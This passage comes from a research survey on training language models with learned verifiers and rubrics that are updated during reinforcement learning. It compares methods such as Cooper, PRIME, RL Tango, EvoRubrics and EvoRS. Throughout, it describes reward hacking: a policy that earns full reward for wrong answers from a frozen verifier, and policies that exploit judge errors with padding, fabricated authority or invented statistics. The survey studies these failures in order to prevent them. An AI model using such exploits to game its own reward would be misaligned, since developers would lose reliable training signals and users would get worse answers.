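Some methods try to prevent collapse by making the labels depend less on the policy's latest answers. *Co-rewarding* produces the labels with a separate reference model, which it updates during training. Label accuracy improved steadily with the updated model but stayed at around 25% with a fixed one. In this case, updating the reference model worked better than freezing it, and both worked better than letting the current policy vote on its own answers.

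*ConsistRM* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models that write out their judgements. It labels each pair of responses by combining the model's current preference with the average of its past pseudo-labels for that pair. A sudden change in the reward model then has less effect on the label, but a mistake the model has made from the beginning remains in the average.

Developers can also monitor the votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervene before a wrong majority takes over. It concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that using a small training set may also help, and that early success often gave way to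 collapse.

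## Should the verifier learn alongside a reasoning model?

Many mathematics and programming problems come with a known answer or a set of tests, so a program can label the policy's newest responses at almost no cost. Developers can use these labels to update a learned verifier at every step, without waiting for annotators or relying on the models' own votes. Studies that compared updated and frozen verifiers found that the updated ones did better. Their advantage over the program's labels alone was less consistent, ranging from half a percentage point to nine points.

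A developer who already has a reliable checking program gains little from a verifier that avoids collapse, because training on the program's verdicts might avoid collapse too.

### What a checking program misses

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known one. On its benchmark of 549 correct and 549 incorrect responses, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 63% of the correct responses, and rejected the rest mostly because they presented the answer in a form it could not read.

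A language model with 4 billion parameters recognised more of the correct responses than the program did, 543 of 549, but it also accepted 58 incorrect ones, compared with the program's 15.

The program's acceptance is therefore strong evidence that a response is correct. Rejection is much weaker evidence of an error, because 204 of the 738 responses the program rejected (28%) were correct. A learned verifier could recognise these correct answers and could also judge the steps of a solution, whereas the program checks only the result.

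### Correcting the verifier at every step

Cooper is a co-training method built around the program's high precision. Hong and colleagues first trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, VerifyRM, on about 59,000 solutions that Math-Verify and a language model had labelled the same way. VerifyRM reads the problem, the known answer and the policy's response. Each training step then works as follows:

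1. The policy writes 16 responses to each problem.
2. VerifyRM scores the responses, and the policy trains on those scores.
3. The system picks, at random, one response that Math-Verify accepts.
4. An assistant language model rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify does not reject the result, the assistant tries again.
5. VerifyRM trains to score the original above the rewritten version.

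If the system cannot build a valid pair for a problem, VerifyRM skips that problem.

The two responses in a pair share much of their wording and layout, so VerifyRM learns to focus on the answer. If the policy's correct solutions contain a phrase that VerifyRM overrates, the rewritten version probably contains it too, and VerifyRM learns not to accept a wrong answer because of it. But the pairs never include wrong answers that the policy wrote itself, so training might not correct an exploit that appears only in those answers.

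Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a frozen copy of VerifyRM and with Math-Verify alone. They trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy on three of the five tests.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 74.1% | 54.6% | 20.2% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 30.8% | 29.7% | 1.4% |
| Math-Verify alone | 76.4% | 57.6% | 23.3% |
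| Cooper | 77.0% | 58.1% | 23.2% |

With the frozen VerifyRM, training went well until about step 120. The average reward then jumped close to its maximum of 1 while accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed. The policy had learned to earn full reward for wrong answers, even though VerifyRM had access to the correct ones. With Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's frozen judge, described earlier, stayed reliable for 100 steps, but this one did too. The two experiments used different models and settings, so their larger judge might have lasted longer, but their run was too short to tell.

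VerifyRM's accuracy on the benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout Cooper's training, so the constant updates did not damage it. But this accuracy does not explain why Cooper avoided the collapse, because the policy exploited the frozen copy, which had 89.4% accuracy on the same benchmark. The benchmark is fixed, so it cannot measure how well either version scored the policy's own exploits.

### Why Cooper barely beat the program

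Across all five tests, Cooper averaged 58.02% and Math-Verify alone averaged 57.48%. A second policy, with 1 billion parameters, showed a similar gap (42.69% against 42.19%). Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

VerifyRM may add less than the program's 63% recall might suggest, because a policy trained on the program's verdicts can learn to write answers that the program can parse. If two correct solutions to the same problem differ only in format, the one the program can parse earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, so training favours the first format. The program's recall on this policy's responses may therefore soon rise well above 63%.

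Cooper also requires training and running a second model and generating the rewritten answers. For problems like these, plain rules would give nearly the same result with less computation. Cooper makes more sense where a program recognises only some correct answers and the policy cannot easily learn to give answers that the program accepts.

### Rewards for individual tokens

A learned verifier can add more when it does something the program cannot, such as judging the middle of a solution. Labelling individual steps is expensive, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, derive rewards for every token from labels on final answers. Their method, PRIME, uses a second language model as the reward model. It starts as a copy of the policy, and the reward for each token is

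r(token) = β × ln [P(token under the reward model) / P(token under the reference model)]

Both probabilities depend on the problem and the text so far. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 10%, the reward model gives it 20%, and β is 0.05, the reward is about 0.035.

The rewards for all the tokens add up to a score for the whole response, and the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula converts this score into a probability that the response is correct. A probability of 90% requires a score of about 2.2. In a 500-token solution, that score means each token is on average about 9% more likely under the reward model than under the reference model.

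The reward model learns to give high probabilities to responses that the program accepts and low ones to those it rejects, so nobody has to label the tokens. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) provides the theoretical basis, arguing that a reward model of this form learns to score steps while it learns to score outcomes. In that study, adding step labels brought no further improvement.

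At the start of training, the reward model and the reference model are identical, so every token gets a reward of zero and every response has an estimated 50% chance of being correct. In each round, the policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems. The program checks them, and the system keeps the problems of medium difficulty, those with both correct and incorrect responses. The reward model then trains on the program's verdicts, and the policy trains on the sum of the token rewards and those verdicts.

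After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME scored 78.2% on MATH-500, compared with 73.2% for one trained on the verdicts alone. Both scored 20.0% on a harder competition test. PRIME also needed only about 40% as many steps to reach the same training accuracy.

Cui and colleagues tested the effect of updating by comparing three reward models. The first learned from additional responses before training and then stayed frozen. The second started from those weights but kept updating. The third was PRIME's usual copy of the starting policy, also updated. The third gave the best results, and the researchers concluded that updating was key to the method's success. But it also had different starting weights from the frozen model, which did worst. Training on the additional responses had hurt performance, so comparing these two models overstates the benefit of updating.

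Token rewards also create new ways to hack the reward. PRIME credits each token with the rewards that follow it, and the survey by Wang and colleagues notes that summing imperfect step rewards this way can amplify their errors. If a phrase gets too much reward, the text before it gets too much credit as well, so the policy learns to write text that leads to that phrase. The program's verdict limits the damage because it remains part of the policy's reward.

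### Verifiers that explain their verdicts

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a verifier that writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The verifier earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the program's, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nothing directly checks its judgements of individual steps. The researchers expect those judgements to improve because careful step-by-step checking leads to more accurate verdicts.

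The policy updates three times for every verifier update. For a solution with K steps, the policy earns 1/K for each step the verifier marks correct and loses 1/K for each step marked incorrect, so splitting a solution into many trivial steps does not raise the total. The policy also earns the program's reward for a correct final answer.

Early in training, the verifier tended to call every solution incorrect. If only 16 of 256 solutions are correct, a verifier that always answers "incorrect" is right 94% of the time. *RL Tango* prevents this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square roots of their numbers. Here, each correct solution counts about 3.9 times as much as an incorrect one.

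A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 46.1% on five mathematics tests, compared with 37.0% for one trained on the program's verdicts alone. This is the largest advantage over plain rules in any of these studies. Both policies received the same number of updates, but the verifier needed extra computation to write its judgements and learn from them.

The comparison with a frozen verifier used a much simpler task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy joined the last letters of several words. With the frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 steps and finished below a policy trained without any verifier. The frozen verifier had judged steps inaccurately from the start, so this result mainly shows that a poor verifier is worse than none. A fairer test would train the verifier thoroughly on the starting policy's responses and then freeze it. When a verifier was trained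 on an unchanging policy, its accuracy soon levelled off, which suggests that the verifier benefits from seeing new kinds of solutions as the policy improves.

Although the researchers updated the verifier, they still reduced the weight on its step judgements from 0.1 to 0.001 to make reward hacking less likely late in training.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, take the same precaution with a policy that judges itself. Before each action in a text game or on a simulated shopping site, the policy writes a short assessment of its progress. At full weight, a positive assessment adds 0.1 to the reward and a negative one subtracts 0.1. Completing the task usually earns 1, so 11 positive assessments would be worth more than success. The researchers give the assessments no weight for the first 40 steps, raise them to full weight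 by step 50, and reduce their weight towards zero between steps 70 and 80, so the final stretch of training depends mostly on whether the policy completes the task.

In a game of household tasks, a policy with 4 billion parameters succeeded 86.7% of the time when trained on task success alone. Having the policy write assessments without rewarding them raised this to 91.4%, and rewarding them raised it to 96.9%. On the shopping site, rewarding the assessments added only 0.8 points to the 77.3% achieved with unrewarded ones. Most of the improvement there came from thinking before acting, which does not require a changing reward.

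### When the labels are less reliable

A correct final answer is good evidence of sound reasoning only if a policy cannot easily reach it by bad reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models rarely reach correct mathematical answers through invalid reasoning. But when a model judges which of two responses is better, a guess is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the response that people preferred, its written explanation was flawed in 26% of cases.

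The policy in their study is itself a judge, so they wanted to reward sound explanations as well as correct choices. Where the data included critiques written by people, they measured whether the policy's explanation made the same main points. They trained a separate reward model, MetaRM, to predict this measure and used it on the much larger set of cases without human critiques.

The online version of MetaRM updates at every step, using the policy's latest explanations and the existing human critiques. The critiques stay useful because the policy keeps judging the same pairs of responses, even as its explanations change. MetaRM can add a bonus only when the policy chooses the response that people preferred, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for a wrong choice.

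This study offers the clearest evidence that freezing a verifier makes it less accurate. Throughout training, the study compared MetaRM's scores for the policy's current explanations with scores based on human critiques. The frozen and updated versions began with similar accuracy, but the frozen one got steadily worse, while the updated one remained accurate and produced a better policy. The complete method, including the comparison with human critiques, added 26% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model and 17% to that of a 32-billion-parameter model.

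*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a less direct anchor. Its method, EAPO, trains a policy to answer questions about very long documents. The policy first quotes evidence, then reasons from it. The reward weights the answer at 0.6, the evidence at 0.3 and the format at 0.1. A language model checks the answer against the reference answer, and a reward model scores the evidence.

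Every 20 steps, the evidence scorer trains on recent cases in which it gave a high score to evidence that accompanied a correct answer or a low score to evidence that accompanied an incorrect one. The system discards the other cases. The scorer therefore learns mainly from its own scores, after the answer check has removed some of the mistakes. If it gives a high score to irrelevant evidence and the policy answers correctly from memory, the case stays in the training data and reinforces the error.

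Updating still helped on a question-answering test, where the policy trained with a frozen scorer stopped improving after about step 50 while the one trained with an updated scorer kept improving. On a separate set of examples, the updated scorer's accuracy at picking the best of six pieces of evidence rose from 69% to 74% over 60 steps. Human annotators reviewed 100 questions that both EAPO and a policy trained without evidence scores had answered correctly. They judged the quoted evidence sufficient in 97.3% of EAPO's responses and 92.6% of the other policy's.

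### Training a judge without using it as the reward

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the risk of a hacked verifier by using only a program's checks to reward the policy for solving problems. The same model also learns to judge. After the program checks a batch of answers, the system turns them into exercises, such as deciding whether an answer is correct, choosing the better of two answers or repairing a wrong one. The model's judgements do not affect its reward for solving problems, so it could not increase that reward by learning to fool itself.

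After training, the model can use its judging skill to review and revise its own answers. On seven tests of mathematics with images, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.2% after ordinary training on the program's verdicts and 56.6% when it also reviewed its answers. With SPARK, it averaged 58.8%. Reviewing helped only after the model had learned to judge. Before training, reviewing lowered its average from 49.1% to 39.9% because it often misjudged its answers.

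### Gains over frozen verifiers and over plain rules

The table shows the two comparisons separately. "Checks alone" means the same kind of training without the learned verifier. For online MetaRM, the check is whether the policy's choice matches the human preference.

| Method | Anchor | Updated verifier against frozen | Learned verifier against checks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Correct responses found by a program | 58.1% against 29.7% on MATH-500 | 58.0% against 57.5% on five tests |
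| PRIME | Program's verdict on each response | An updated version did best, but its starting weights also differed | 41.0% against 38.1% on seven tests |
| RL Tango | Program's verdict on each response | Updated version did better on a toy task | 46.1% against 37.0% on five tests |
| EAPO | Agreement between evidence scores and answers | Frozen version levelled off after step 50 | 63.1% against 59.2% on eight tests |
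| Online MetaRM | Human critiques and preferences | Frozen version lost accuracy and produced a worse policy | 63.4% against 61.6% on seven tests |
| SPARK | Program's verdict on each response | Not compared | 58.8% against 56.6% on seven tests |

(Some of the published averages do not match the individual scores behind them, so the figures for PRIME and online MetaRM are recalculated from those scores. The papers give 36.9% for PRIME's checks-alone policy and 64.8% for online MetaRM. For the frozen VerifyRM, Hong and colleagues give an average of 38.91%, but its five scores average 29.17%. Hong and colleagues repeat the higher figure on their project page.)

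The last column measures the combined effect of updating a learned verifier and everything else the verifier adds, including feedback on individual steps. EAPO's policy also improved with a frozen scorer at first, so updating can account for only part of its 3.9-point gain. To isolate the effect of updating, researchers would need to train a good verifier in advance and run it both frozen and updated on the same tests. Cooper comes closest to this comparison, and its frozen verifier collapsed.

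The tests also differ in difficulty and the policies differ in size, so the table is not a fair ranking of the methods. But it suggests that learned verifiers help more when they judge something the program doesn't check. Cooper's verifier judges only the final answer, which the program already checks fairly well, and it has the smallest gain.

### Tasks without a check

Hong and colleagues list the need for a checking tool as a limitation of Cooper, because many tasks have no clear standard of correctness. One possible solution is to update a verifier on tasks with checkable answers and then use it on tasks without them. Moonshot AI's critic for Kimi K2, described earlier, works this way.

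This approach relies on judging skill transferring between kinds of task, and SPARK provides some evidence that it does. All of SPARK's judging exercises came from mathematics, but the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a broader benchmark of judgements about images and text rose from 47.7% to 62.7%. Ordinary training on the program's verdicts had already raised it to 51.5%. On a benchmark of text responses, accuracy rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.2 points on the first benchmark and 3.3 on the second. Both benchmarks are fixed tests, so neither involved a policy training against the judge.

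Some skills are more likely to transfer than others. A critic that learns to spot arithmetic errors in mathematical solutions may also notice them in a business plan. But suppose the policy learns to flatter users who ask for advice because this raises its score. Solutions to mathematics problems contain little flattery, and the checking program would accept a correct solution whether or not it praised the user. The labels therefore don't teach the critic to penalize flattery, however often it updates, and its judgement of the policy's advice goes out of date even as it keeps up with the policy's mathematics.

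Developers can instead include human judgements of open-ended responses in the same training. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues) trains one model as both policy and reward model in a single phase. Online MetaRM can reuse its human critiques throughout training only because its policy keeps judging the same pairs of responses. A policy that gives advice writes new responses as it trains, and a critique of an earlier response may not apply to a later one. Developers would still need people to judge some of the new responses, or written criteria that apply to any response.

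## What happens when written scoring criteria change during training?

A rubric can score responses that no person has judged, but a fixed rubric becomes less informative as the policy learns to satisfy it. Developers can add or rewrite criteria during training. Policies trained this way usually outperformed those trained with fixed rubrics, though often by only a point or two and not in every test. The main danger is that an automatic system may choose criteria that distinguish responses well but barely relate to quality. New criteria also do little to correct a judge model that misapplies them.

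### How a rubric saturates

To turn a rubric into a reward, a program divides the points that the judge awards by the maximum:

score = points earned / sum of all positive points

The response about chest pain in the earlier example earned four of seven possible points, so its score is 4/7, or about 0.57.

As described earlier, the policy learns from how its responses to the same prompt compare. GRPO, a common training algorithm, expresses this as an advantage for each response:

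advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Reward saturation happens when nearly every response to a prompt passes. The scores in a group become equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a rubric has five criteria, the policy writes four responses to each prompt, and each response meets each criterion independently with the same probability. If that probability is 70%, the four responses almost never all get full marks. At 95%, they all do on 36% of prompts, and at 99%, on 82%.

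The remaining differences can also distort the policy's training. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A tiny scoring error by the judge can therefore affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality.

In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in a policy trained for 120 steps on writing tasks with fixed rubrics. When they scored its responses with a yes-or-no checklist, the share of prompts on which every response got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. With continuous scores, that share fell from 50% to 34%, even though the average score went up. How fast a rubric saturates therefore depends on how the judge scores responses as well as on the rubric's criteria.

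### Criteria from pairs of responses

A fixed rubric can also omit something important. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, even though one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility.

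Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences at every training step:

1. The current policy and a comparison policy each write eight responses to a prompt.
2. A language model compares the responses in pairs and turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted criteria.
3. The system removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge scores the current policy's responses on the human-written criteria and the new ones together.

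The comparison policy can be the starting policy or the policy from just before the latest update. With the second option, a 7-billion-parameter policy won 55.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, compared with 46.4% for a policy trained on the human-written rubrics alone. Much of this gain came from longer responses, and correcting for length reduced the win rates to 30.4% and 28.0%. Gains in accuracy were also small, from 36.2% to 38.1% on graduate-level science questions and from 79.9% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems.

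Comparing pairs of responses seems to matter, since the AlpacaEval win rate was only 48.1% when the language model wrote new criteria after reading one response at a time. Rezaei and colleagues also evaluated the policies on their own test sets using a different model from the training judge, so the gains there could not have come just from the policy learning the training judge's quirks.

The paper includes a proof that the error in each policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding a missing criterion therefore lowers this limit. But the proof assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover the harm that adding an irrelevant criterion could do.

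### Criteria from new evidence

A language model that writes criteria from memory may not know what a good answer should contain. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for an 8-billion-parameter policy that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes reports with citations. Before training, the system runs a search for each question, and a language model uses the results to write initial criteria. These stay in place throughout training, like the fixed set in *AMARIS*.

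At every step, the language model also reads several of the policy's responses and the evidence its searches found, then proposes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful evidence that the rubric doesn't yet mention, and negative ones penalise bad behaviour, such as copying source text verbatim to improve citation scores. After scoring the responses, the system deletes any added criterion on which they all score the same. Of the rest, it keeps a limited number whose scores have the largest standard deviations.

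In one demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained a policy on a single request for a survey paper. Some responses unexpectedly contained Python code. The system added criteria that penalised irrelevant code, and the code became less common.

Adding criteria during training improved average performance on three benchmarks by up to two points compared with using only the initial search-based criteria, and the gap widened as training went on. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the policy's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so the added criteria account for a small part of its overall progress.

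Searching seems to have made the criteria more specific. About 52% of the criteria added during training required particular content, such as naming two benchmarks instead of just discussing benchmarks. So did 56% of the initial search-based criteria, but only 22% of the criteria written without a search.

The method does not need a judge much stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models that wrote and applied the criteria with the 8-billion-parameter model that the policy had started from. After 1,000 steps, average performance had risen by 4.4 points, versus 5.7 with the GPT models.

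### Training a model to write rubrics

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer along with the policy. Both use the same language model, with a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. At each step, the policy writes four answers to a medical question and the rubric writer produces four rubrics. A judge scores every answer under every rubric, and each answer's reward is its average score.

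The rubric writer earns a reward for spreading the answers' scores apart. If Sᵢⱼ is the score of answer i under rubric j, S̄ⱼ is that rubric's average score, and M is the number of answers, then

spread reward = √[(1/M) × Σᵢ (Sᵢⱼ − S̄ⱼ)²]

This is the standard deviation of the scores, so it is zero for a saturated rubric. But the formula doesn't depend on what the criteria require. The table shows three one-criterion rubrics applied to four answers about chest pain.

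| Criterion | Answers that meet it | Spread reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advises calling an ambulance | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Warns against driving to hospital | 3 of 4 | 0.43 |
| Opens with a greeting | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

The highest possible spread is 0.50 when all points are positive. The greeting earns the most even though it is irrelevant to the medical advice, so the policy would learn to greet people.

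Two other terms tie the rubric writer to rubrics written by medical experts, which serve as an anchor. For the first, a judge rates the similarity between the generated rubric and the expert rubric from 0 to 10, and the reward is that rating divided by 10. For the second, the policy revises each answer using the generated rubric, and the reward is

improvement reward = average of (revised answer's score − original answer's score)

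with both scores taken from the expert rubric. A greeting criterion would earn little from either term, since experts did not ask for greetings and adding one would not raise the expert score. A fourth term rewards criteria that differ from each other in meaning. All four terms have equal weight.

The anchor does not completely rule out irrelevant criteria. Suppose a rubric gives five points for recommending an ambulance, which all four answers do, and five for including a greeting, which two do. The scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the spread reward is 0.25. If the other terms stayed the same, that reward would more than offset a two-point drop in the similarity rating.

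The rubric writer also made more serious mistakes. One rubric in the paper, for a question about severe throat swelling, deducts seven points for naming specific danger signs and six for explaining clearly when to seek emergency care. The spread reward does not prevent this kind of error, because a criterion can separate answers just as widely by deducting points as by adding them.

### What happened without expert rubrics

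Ding and colleagues also tested a version without expert rubrics. It has no similarity term and measures improvement with the generated rubric itself. In the chest-pain example, adding a greeting to the two answers that lack one would raise the average score from 0.5 to 1, so the greeting criterion would earn 0.5 for improvement as well as 0.5 for spread, while the ambulance criterion would earn nothing for either.

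The table shows results for a policy with 4 billion parameters. HealthBench Hard comes from the same collection as the training questions, while RaR-Medicine is a separate medical test. MT-Bench scores general conversation from 1 to 10, and FollowBench measures how often a response follows every instruction.

| Policy | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
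| Original model | 22.5% | 56.0% | 7.82 | 47.8% |
| After imitating example answers | 23.8% | 45.7% | 7.50 | 38.8% |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 6.04 | 32.5% |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.74 | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 6.55 | 34.5% |

The version without expert rubrics kept most of the gain on HealthBench Hard, but on the other three tests it scored lower than even the imitation-trained policy from which reinforcement learning started. The gains therefore did not extend beyond questions like those in training, though the paper describes the results as meaningful gains without external supervision. The expert rubrics seem to have kept the new criteria useful for a wider range of questions.

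Full EvoRubrics did much better than fixed expert rubrics on every test in the table. With the rubric writer frozen, performance was between the two, so part of the advantage came from using generated rubrics and the rest from updating the rubric writer. The full method took 78% more training time than fixed rubrics.

The size of these gains is uncertain because Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gains may come from the trained model exploiting the judge's mistakes.

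Rubric writers can also help with reasoning. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Ding et al., 2026) describes a method that uses self-evolving rubrics to supplement checks against known answers. Those answers provide a fixed reference that open-ended medical questions lack, but they limit the method to problems with a clear right answer.

### Changing the scoring system as well as the criteria

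A new criterion may have little effect if the scoring system gives it little weight. Suppose a response scores 0.9 on each of six criteria, and developers add a seventh that penalises invented statistics. If the response scores 0 on the new criterion, its average falls only to 0.77. If the system instead multiplies the original average by a penalty factor of 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

Scoring methods also differ in what they detect. Li and colleagues scored 20 responses that relied on made-up authority, such as fabricated citations. The responses averaged 0.96 out of 1 with a checklist, 0.71 with continuous scoring, and 0.42 with a method that deducts points for flaws.

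The EvoRS method can change the criteria, the scoring method and the way the scores combine. It starts with one fixed rubric. Every five training steps, a language model called the designer reads recent responses and their scores, looks for a problem and proposes several revisions. *Rubric Armor* uses simulated attacks to repair a rubric before training, whereas EvoRS works from the responses the policy writes during training.

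Before adopting a revision, EvoRS tests it by replay. The system selects prompts whose saved responses had low scores, high scores or widely varying scores, plus some at random, with three prompts of each kind. The current scoring system and each proposed revision then score the same responses. A revision qualifies only if it meets these conditions:

- It runs without errors on every response.
- None of six measures, including bias, stability and risk of hacking, falls by 0.05 or more.
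- The scores have a standard deviation of at least 0.02 and a range of at least 0.05.

If several revisions qualify, the system chooses the one that best corrects the problem without disturbing the scores of good responses. If none improves on the current version, the system keeps that version.

At step 25 of one writing run, the designer noticed that responses to the same prompt got similar scores and often looked like templates. The chosen revision tightened three of the six criteria to penalise unfilled placeholders, unsupported details and visible word counts. On 48 saved responses, it raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.067 to 0.073. In other cases, rescoring saved responses led the system to reject a change. For example, it rejected a stricter penalty for text that mixed writing systems because the penalty also lowered the scores of ordinary technical writing.

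Replay makes the comparison fair because only the scoring changes. But it cannot show how the policy will behave after training on the new reward, because the saved responses come from a policy trained on the old one. A revision could pass the test and still contain a loophole that none of those responses uses.

### Did EvoRS beat a comprehensive fixed rubric?

Li and colleagues trained policies with 4 billion parameters on writing and roleplay. Three language models that had no part in scoring the training responses judged the results. The table also shows hack rates, or how often the policies used certain tricks that a judge might overrate. For roleplay, the rate is per turn.

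| Training | Writing quality | Writing hack rate | Roleplay quality | Roleplay hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubrics for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS, changing criteria only | 56.6 | 6.0% | 61.2 | 6.5% |
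| EvoRS's final system, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 5.4% | 60.6 | 7.2% |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The gain from EvoRS in writing was very small. It beat fixed per-prompt rubrics on 502 test prompts, lost on 463 and tied on 29. In roleplay, it won 145 of 194 simulated conversations. A count of repetition, which doesn't rely on a judge, supports the roleplay result. Repeated sentences made up 1.1% of the EvoRS policy's dialogue, compared with 7.0% for the starting policy and 15.8% for the policy trained with fixed per-prompt rubrics.

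In the most important comparison, Li and colleagues trained a new policy from the start with the final EvoRS scoring system, which they kept fixed. Although this system included all the improvements EvoRS had discovered, the new policy scored 5.1 points lower in roleplay and 0.7 points lower in writing than the original EvoRS policy. They conclude that even a comprehensive reward system becomes unreliable if it stays fixed, so it has to change throughout training.

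The hacking audit only partly supports that conclusion. The fixed system had a higher hack rate than full EvoRS in roleplay but a lower one in writing, so its lower writing quality doesn't appear to come from more hacking, at least of the kinds the audit covered. The final system may have been badly suited to early training because the designer had adjusted it to a later policy's responses. A fixed rubric designed to work at every stage might do better, but the study did not test one.

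Changing the criteria alone helped little in roleplay, where most of the gain required changing the scoring method or how the scores were combined. Without replay to choose between revisions, the hack rate in writing rose from 6.5% to 10.8%, and roleplay quality fell by 3.2 points.

The audit has two weaknesses. Li and colleagues defined the tricks from the starting policy's responses, so the audit could miss any trick a policy first learned during training. They also state that the designer was never shown the audit's categories, but the advice it received for writing tasks included almost the same ones, such as fabricated authority and responses that certify their own quality. The low hack rate may partly measure how well the designer followed that advice.

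The study's uncertainty estimates cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. EvoRS also takes about 57% longer per step than training with one fixed rubric.

### Tests by other researchers

Results from rival research teams are less favourable to changing criteria. Li and colleagues found that DR Tulu's method did slightly worse than fixed rubrics on both of their tasks. Neither task involved searching for evidence, which was a major source of new criteria in the original work.

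Ding and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics on HealthBench Hard. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 37.7% with OnlineRubrics and 38.3% with fixed expert rubrics. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 8.0% and 27.8%. But their version added new criteria to a growing pool, whereas the original algorithm extracts a new set at every step. Irrelevant criteria that stay in the pool could gradually outweigh the expert ones.

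### Which exploits can new criteria catch?

New criteria are better at correcting omissions in a rubric than mistakes by the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the two separately. To study the judge's mistakes, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three stronger judges rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%.

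The judges made three kinds of mistakes, which were about equally common: accepting a response that met only part of a criterion, giving credit for something the response only implied, and accepting content that was related to the criterion but didn't meet it. These proportions hardly changed during training, and the weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistakes.

Rewording may prevent some of these errors. A criterion that requires both a diagnosis and a reason could become two criteria, so that the diagnosis alone earns only half the points. But a person or model first has to detect that the judge is giving too much credit. More criteria also give a weak judge more chances to make mistakes.

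The rubric's omissions remained a problem even with the strong training judge. The three stronger judges preferred the trained policy's medical responses to the starting policy's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

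The rubrics may have encouraged this because 90.2% of their weight rewarded a response for containing something, while only 8.6% required it to be correct or to avoid something. During training, responses went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to 42.5%, but satisfied slightly fewer of the second kind. The researchers suggest adding negative criteria or updating rubrics during training but did not test either.

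Negative criteria can address visible problems such as padding or irrelevant code, as DR Tulu's did. False claims are harder to catch because a model comparing two responses may miss a plausible error, especially if both contain it. Searching for evidence helps, which is a reason to expect DR Tulu's search-based criteria to work better on factual questions than criteria written from memory.

An exploit can also become too common to catch, as it can when a reward model is refreshed late. If every response to a prompt contains the same invented statistic, a criterion that penalises the statistic gives them all the same score. DR Tulu's system would then delete the criterion, and EvoRubrics would give it no reward for spread in scores. OnlineRubrics can avoid this problem by comparing the current policy's responses with the starting policy's.

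Deleting criteria on which every response scores the same can also undo a successful penalty. Once the policy stops writing irrelevant code, every response passes the criterion that penalizes it, so DR Tulu's system removes that criterion. The policy could then start writing irrelevant code again until the system detects it and adds a new penalty. Keeping successful penalties would take more judging time, but it would prevent this cycle.

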